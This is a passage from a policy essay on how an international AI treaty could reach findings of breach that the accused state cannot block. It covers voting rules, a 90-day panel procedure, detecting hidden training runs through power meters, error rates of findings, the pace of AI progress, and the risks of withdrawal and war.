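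The earlier draft also allows unilateral Protective Actions, but the Council would review them by majority vote and report to a conference of all members. The state that acted therefore could not block criticism on its own. That is a better check than the later draft provides, although a review after the fact could not prevent the destruction of a country's data centres.

The earlier draft lets a developer start a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend that time without limit. The later draft requires written approval, so the developer cannot start if the agency does not respond. In the later draft, MIRI's researchers made it easier to stop a medium-sized training run in advance but harder to condemn an illegal one afterwards.

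### Applying the two rules to the drafts

Adding consensus minus one or reverse consensus would affect the two councils very differently. The table assumes that enough members attend, except where it mentions absences, and that the technical staff write the report that reverse consensus applies to.

| Accused state | Who can block a finding as drafted | Under consensus minus one | Under reverse consensus |
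|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China, in the MIRI draft | Either of them | Only the one not accused | Only both together |
| Any other member, in the MIRI draft | The United States or China | The United States or China | Only both together |
| A Council member, in the earlier draft | Eight of 15 by voting, or six by staying away | Any Council member except the accused | Only all members present together |

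Applying consensus minus one to the MIRI draft would remove the accused power's veto and leave its rival as the only judge, as it would on any two-member council. Neither power is likely to accept that. The rule would not help a complainant seeking a finding against an ally that one of the powers protects, because both Council members would still have to agree.

Consensus minus one would be a step backwards in the earlier draft. A majority can already outvote the accused state and its friends, so requiring consensus among the other 14 members would give each of them a veto it does not have now. Excluding the accused state's vote but keeping the majority rule would be a smaller and more sensible change.

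Under reverse consensus, the United States and China would each lose their veto over findings against themselves and their allies. Whichever of them was complaining would benefit most, and other states would gain less. If India accused the United States and the technical body agreed, India would still need China to oppose rejecting the report, and China might give up its opposition in exchange for something else. The two powers could also agree to reject reports against each other, a bargain that is far more realistic between two governments than among the WTO's 166 members.

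The rule would also depend on a technical body that neither power controlled. As drafted, either power could veto the report before it reached the Council. The two powers would also appoint the technical body's head by consensus for a four-year term, so either could leave the post empty, as the United States has done with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. In the earlier draft, it would take six of the 15 members to block an appointment.

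Neither draft would be easy to change after it took effect. The United States and China can amend the MIRI draft by agreement between themselves, and the other members can only make recommendations. An amendment to the earlier draft passes only if every member accepts it, or if the Council recommends it and no member rejects it within 90 days. In both cases, a state that benefits from the voting rules could refuse to change them.

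### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration has opposed giving international bodies authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In the same week, though, Trump proposed an international system that would use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The accord of September 2026 likewise calls for American companies to accept outside auditors but does not subject the United States to judgement by other states.

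The Biden administration was friendlier to treaties but also cautious about binding rules. It signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 after helping to narrow it. Hoxtell reports that American officials could also use the convention to compete with rivals such as China, which took no part in the negotiations. A treaty made partly for that purpose was unlikely to give the United States and China a way to judge each other's compliance.

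China has been more positive about international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions about an international body to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But the 2023 initiative also stressed national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Supporting an organisation where states cooperate does not commit China to accepting one that can rule against it.

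The two governments agreed on a narrower point in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They announced no inspections and no way to settle an accusation that one side had broken the commitment.

MIRI does not expect the two countries to adopt its draft all at once. It proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then direct lines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and shared tests of verification methods. These steps are easier to agree on because neither government would have to accept an outside judgement. They also postpone the hardest question, whether either power would let others find it in breach, until the two negotiate binding limits.

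The later draft is closer to what both governments might accept, because each would keep its veto and rely mostly on its own intelligence. But it conflicts with positions both have taken. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors approve training runs on American soil, and China would have to explain to other countries why their equal right to AI did not include a vote.

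## Could an AI agreement make findings that the accused state cannot block?

Members of an AI agreement could write a procedure for making findings whether or not the accused state cooperates, and they could take most of it from existing trade law. The procedure would work best against a state that had trained a model at a site other governments knew about, and could do little about sites nobody had found.

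Suppose the imagined treaty with the ten-state council caps training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One member's satellite images and chip sales records suggest that a data centre in another member's territory holds about 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors and has run at full power for six weeks. The accused state replies that the centre is only running finished models for customers. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, a training run at this site would pass the cap after about 29 days and exceed it by about 40% after six weeks.

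### A timetable of 90 days

The steps below roughly follow the WTO's order, with much shorter deadlines. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Day | Step | What the accused state could try | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The complainant files its evidence | Ignoring the complaint or wiping records | The case continues without a reply, and a duty to keep records begins at once |
| 7 | The council sets up a panel unless every member present agrees not to | Objecting to the panel | The objection has no effect, because the complainant will not agree to drop its own case |
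| 10 | The secretariat draws three panellists by lot from a standing list | Rejecting names or withholding money | A party can reject a name only for a conflict of interest, and members pay for cases in advance |
| 13 | The accused state opens the site and its records | Refusing or delaying | The panel may treat the refusal as evidence of a breach |
| 45 | The panel reports | Asking for more time | The panel must report on the evidence it has |
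| 52 | The council adopts the report unless every member present rejects it or either side requests a review | Requesting a review to gain time | Each case gets one review, with a deadline |
| 85 | A second panel reports | Keeping the second panel empty | The secretariat draws it by lot too, and the first report goes forward if the review does not finish |
| 90 | If both panels found a breach, the council adopts the finding unless every member present rejects it | Giving notice of withdrawal | Notice lasts 12 months, and open cases continue |
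| 104 | The council votes separately on consequences | Voting against them | The accused state has no vote, and two thirds of the other members can decide |

Five weeks is short for an investigation. WTO rules give panels a target of three months even in urgent cases, and the chemical weapons investigators took almost two years to name those responsible for the 2017 attacks in Syria. But the three experts who examined the war in Ukraine under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism reported in about six weeks. A panel investigating a training run would have a narrower question than theirs and could start with any monitoring data already collected under the treaty, though some deadlines would probably still slip.

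The rule on unfinished reviews prevents an appeal into the void, but it also lets a single panel's report take effect without a completed review. Members could limit the damage by allowing only mild measures, such as extra monitoring, on the basis of such a report.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the Executive Council fund the whole regular budget, so the United States or China could withhold an inquiry's funding without casting a vote. The WTO pays its panellists from its general budget, which is safer only as long as members pay their dues. A prepaid fund large enough for several cases would mostly solve this problem, because three experts and a small staff cost very little compared with a data centre.

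### Drawing the panel by lot

Members should not choose a standing list of experts by consensus, because any one of them could then keep it empty. Instead, each of the ten members could nominate three experts for fixed terms, making a list of 30, with no power to reject another member's nominees. For each case, the secretariat would remove the six experts the two parties nominated and draw three from the remaining 24. Those three would decide by majority.

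If the accused state has one ally, and the ally's three nominees are all loyal, the chance that they form a majority on the panel is about 3%. With three such allies, it rises to 31%. The complainant's allies could stack the list in the same way. So the draw protects a case from a single ally but not from a bloc. Members might therefore want scientific academies to fill some of the places.

Outside trade, governments have also accepted appointments they cannot veto. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the president of the convention's tribunal can name arbitrators when a state refuses to. In 2013 China rejected a case that the Philippines had brought over the South China Sea and took no part in choosing the arbitrators. China could not stop them from hearing the case, and in 2016 they ruled mostly for the Philippines. China has never accepted the ruling.

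### What a refusal proves

The accused state's best chance of escaping the finding is to keep the panel away from the evidence. Treating refused access as evidence of a breach, which lawyers call adverse inference, makes this tactic much less useful. The WTO has a version of this rule in its agreement on subsidies, under which panels should draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate in gathering information.

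Refusing access to inspectors is limited evidence of a breach on its own, because innocent states have secrets too. Suppose that one complaint in five is true, that guilty states refuse access 90% of the time, and that innocent states refuse 30% of the time because the site also does military or commercial work. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach from 20% to 43%, which is not enough to condemn the accused state. The treaty could protect secrets by, for example, having inspectors check the chips' activity without copying the model. If such protections reduced the refusal rate among innocent states to 5%, a refusal would raise the probability of a breach to 82%. Strong confidentiality rules would therefore help the complainant, even though they restrict what the inspectors see.

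The complainant should also have to present some independent evidence before the panel draws any inference from a refusal of access. Otherwise a government could ask to inspect a rival's most sensitive military laboratory and obtain a finding against the rival simply because it refused.

The panel could not rely on figures from national regulators alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the regulatory systems it compares, including those of the EU and the United Kingdom, has an independent technical way to check that developers report their training compute accurately. Physical measurements would be more useful because they do not depend on the operator's honesty.

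Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In their simulations, the best of eight ways to hide a run escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, hiding a run also took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

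These figures are impressive, but they come from simulated data. Because the meter detects a regular cycle, other work with a similar cycle can set it off. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day, a thousand compliant data centres would produce about one false alarm a day. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to open a case, but not enough to decide it. The meter would not measure FLOP directly, but the panel could use the site's power use and the length of the run to estimate the largest the run could have been.

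A second instrument would help, such as the sensor described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which measures the current that feeds the chips. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes in one test, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of measurement periods when the chips were generating text and 0.1% of periods when they were idle. But both instruments measure electricity, so one disguise might fool both. Staff interviews or purchase records would be a more independent check.

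### How often would a panel be wrong?

Suppose that governments file 1,000 complaints, of which 200 are true. A panel finds a breach in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones. It makes 180 correct findings of breach and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of these findings are wrong. The share is this high because false complaints outnumber true ones by four to one.

More generally, if *b* is the share of complaints that are true, *d* the share of breaches the panel detects and *f* the share of innocent states it condemns, the share of findings that are wrong is

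(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*]

If a second, independent panel with the same accuracy must also agree, the two panels together condemn 162 of the 200 guilty states and 8 of the 800 innocent ones. Only about 5% of findings are then wrong, but the share of breaches missed rises from 10% to 19%.

| Share of complaints that are true | Wrong findings with one panel | Wrong findings with two independent panels |
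|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 19% |
| 20% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

The quality of the complaints matters as much as that of the panel. If governments used the procedure to harass each other and only one complaint in 20 was true, even two panels would make a wrong finding almost a fifth of the time. This is a reason to make complainants pay the costs of frivolous cases.

In the main example, adding the second panel prevents 72 wrong findings but causes 18 more breaches to be missed. It is worth having unless a missed breach is more than four times as bad as a wrong finding. Somebody who thinks an illegal training run could end in catastrophe will put the ratio much higher. But the complainant can return with new evidence after a missed breach, while a wrongly condemned state may leave the treaty. The sensible compromise is probably to let one panel's report justify closer monitoring but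 require two for penalties.

All this depends on the second panel being independent. If it repeated half of the first panel's wrong findings, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty meter, 40 innocent states would be condemned instead of 8, and about 20% of findings would be wrong. The review should therefore use different people and, as far as possible, different evidence. Unlike a WTO appeal, it would also have to reconsider the facts, or it could not catch a misread power meter.

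### Ninety days is a long time in AI

The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow during a case at that pace and at half that pace.

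| Procedure | Length | Growth at the measured pace | Growth at half that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model procedure without a review | 52 days | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Model procedure with a review | 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| WTO timetable, from complaint to adopted appeal report | About 15 months | 18 times | 4.2 times |

The slower column is there because the measurements are disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every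 variation of the analysis, although the horizons were much less certain. Both could be right, because the trend could hold on tests but be weaker in messy everyday work.

Progress could also speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

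Whichever figures are right, a WTO-length case would be far too slow. By the time it ended, the disputed model would probably be obsolete and others would have copied whatever made it dangerous. The 90-day procedure is acceptable but still slow. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, though with a very wide margin of error. A developer could release a new model while two panels were still considering the previous one.

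The data centre in the example would also keep training during the case, and the run would reach about 4.5 times the cap by day 90. The panel should therefore be able to order a temporary pause once it has seen enough evidence to take the complaint seriously. A pause on day 13 would hold the run to about 1.9 times the cap. Since most complaints in the example are false, the order should cover only training, so that an innocent operator could keep serving customers while inspectors watched the chips.

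Pausing a training run does not undo the training already done. A government can repeal an illegal tariff, but it cannot make engineers forget a method, and copies of a model are easy to hide. The remedies would have to cover the model as well as the training run, for instance by requiring the state to hand over or delete the model.

The cap would become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months, while legal thresholds stay fixed. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A treaty that grants this power should specify which cap applies to a run that began before the change. Otherwise, the parties would spend much of the 90 days arguing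 about which one applies.

### What no voting rule can remove

A panel cannot inspect a site that nobody has found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of enforcement do. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a hidden 10-megawatt site would take almost ten months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only about three days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

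Chip records narrow the search but do not complete it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Adverse inference does not help here, because a state can refuse access to a building only after someone has asked to see it.

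A voting rule cannot make a government complain. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, governments can request challenge inspections but never have. An AI treaty could let its secretariat open a case when monitoring data passed a fixed threshold, so governments would not have to accuse each other. The threshold would have to be high because a large network of meters would produce many false alarms.

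The last obstacle is that the accused state can ignore the finding. The other members can then restrict its access to chips or suspend its vote, but the effect of those measures depends on which countries make the chips and which rely on the accused state for other things. A small country that imports its chips would feel them immediately, while the United States or China would have many ways to retaliate.

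### The same case with one ally on the council

Under consensus minus one, an ally of the accused state could end the case by objecting as soon as the council had to make a decision, but under reverse consensus its objection would have no effect.

An ally that objected only half the time could still block many findings. If each of the other seven uninvolved members objected 2% of the time, independently of the rest, a finding would pass 43% of the time. If the council also needed consensus to set up the panel, appoint its members and order access, a case would need four unblocked decisions, including the finding itself, and would get them only about 4% of the time. Even with no ally, and eight members each objecting 2% of the time, it would get all four only 52% of the time.

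A second panel is a better check on mistaken findings than the veto because it looks at the evidence. The veto would make sense as a check if states objected mainly when they thought a panel had got the facts wrong, but a loyal ally objects regardless. In the error example, that ally blocks the 162 correct findings along with the 8 wrong ones.

### Would the United States and China sign?

Great powers have mostly refused to let others judge their security policy. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. On this evidence, a treaty that let a randomly chosen panel condemn the United States or China looks unrealistic.

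Trade is the main counterexample. The United States, the EU, China and Russia all accepted the WTO's reverse consensus rule so that they could use it against each other, though the threat of unilateral American sanctions helped bring it about. Major powers might accept a similar rule in an AI agreement on the same basis if each feared its rival's secret training runs more than a finding against itself.

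The two powers would see the risk differently, though. American officials might expect journalists and whistleblowers to expose a violation in the United States long before anybody exposed one in China. Chinese officials might expect most complaints to rest on American intelligence that a panel could not fully check. Using the same meters and inspections at both countries' data centres would ease both worries, but only at declared sites.

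Negotiators could also propose a more limited automatic rule. At first, it might cover only questions of fact at declared sites, such as whether a run exceeded the cap, and leave consequences to negotiation. It could also start on a trial basis, as the GATT's 1989 reforms did, or carry an expiry date, like the snapback rule for Iran. A broad exception for national security would attract more signatures too, but it would let the accused state block findings again.

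This seems to me the most serious of the four objections, and good drafting alone cannot answer it. The procedure is realistic only if both governments want limits on AI badly enough to accept being caught breaking them.

### Leaving after a loss

Powerful states sometimes withdraw from a court's jurisdiction after it rules against them. After the International Court of Justice decided in 1984 that it could hear a case Nicaragua had brought over American support for rebels, the United States stopped taking part and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It then ignored the judgment of 1986. China rejected the South China Sea ruling but remained in the Law of the Sea Convention. A state often loses less by ignoring a finding than by leaving the treaty, because a state that stays keeps the treaty's other benefits.

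A long notice period can make it harder for a state to avoid a finding by leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice, which leaves ample time for the 90-day procedure. A state that gave notice when the complaint arrived would still face the finding, provided that the treaty allowed open cases to continue. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days' notice, the withdrawal would take effect just as the procedure ended, so any delay would favour the accused state. The treaty should also suspend a departing state's right to vote on its own case and on the terms of its exit.

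Members could go further and make leaving the agreement physically difficult. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power shut down the other's chips, and chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. They also suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. They did not put these measures in their draft.

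An exit clause makes governments more willing to join a treaty and accept strict rules, because they can leave if things go badly. A treaty with no practical way out might be very stable but attract no members. But easy exit is more dangerous in an AI agreement than in most treaties, because one departure could prompt other states to restart their own programmes. Governments would probably accept little more than twelve months' notice with full monitoring, and they may reject the demand that a departing state give up its chips.

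A finding still has some value if the guilty state leaves, because the other members would have an official record of why it left and could more easily agree on export controls. It would be more worrying if an innocent state left after two panels had wrongly condemned it. The 5% error rate matters because such a state would lose its trust in the agreement and might start the programme it was accused of running.

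### Findings as grounds for war

The Iraq war shows the risk that states will use a finding of breach to justify force. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations. Several members stressed that the resolution did not automatically permit the use of force. The United States and the United Kingdom still relied on it in their legal case for invading in March 2003, although inspectors had not found the weapons they were looking for.

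On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had been planning the attack for months, so the finding probably did not cause the attack, though it made the attack easier to defend.

If attacks followed a single panel's findings, nearly a third of the targets in the earlier example would be innocent. Two panels would reduce that to one in 20, which is still alarming for a decision to bomb a data centre.

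The treaty should therefore keep the finding separate from any response and state plainly that a finding does not authorise force. This clause would not stop a government that had already decided to attack, but it would make the attack harder to present as enforcement of the treaty. It would also clearly improve on the MIRI draft's Protective Actions. A quick and credible procedure would give a worried government some reason to wait.

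The panel might also clear the accused state, which could calm a crisis. The Iraq case offers little encouragement, though, since inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in early 2003 and the invasion went ahead anyway.

### Who checks the panel?

Under reverse consensus, three unelected people could in effect issue a binding decision against a government. They might misunderstand the technology, favour one side or stretch the treaty to cover conduct its members never meant to ban.

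A panel under an AI agreement could easily adopt two protections from the WTO. A WTO panel shows the parties its draft and must address their comments in the final report, a step that would catch many simple errors. The individual opinions of WTO panellists are anonymous, so governments have less chance to punish the panellists. A panel under an AI agreement should also decide only the questions raised in the complaint.

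Secrecy is a harder problem, because the public cannot judge a report it cannot read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that this problem can be serious even when the subject cooperates. Anthropic gave METR deep access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

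A treaty panel could publish a similar table and give the full evidence, in strict confidence, to the review panel and council members. Outsiders would still have to trust the people who had seen the evidence, but they would know how much of the case rested on secret material. The accused state also could not demand secrecy and then complain that the panel had proved nothing.

The members also need a way to correct a panel's reading of the treaty. Suppose the two panels decide that merging two models counts as a single training run, but most members disagree. The treaty could let the council change the rule for future cases by eight votes out of ten, without reopening the decided case. WTO members had no usable way to do this, and the United States blocked the appointment of judges instead. If members drew their panels by lot, a frustrated major power could not block appointments, and it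 would be more likely to stop paying or leave.
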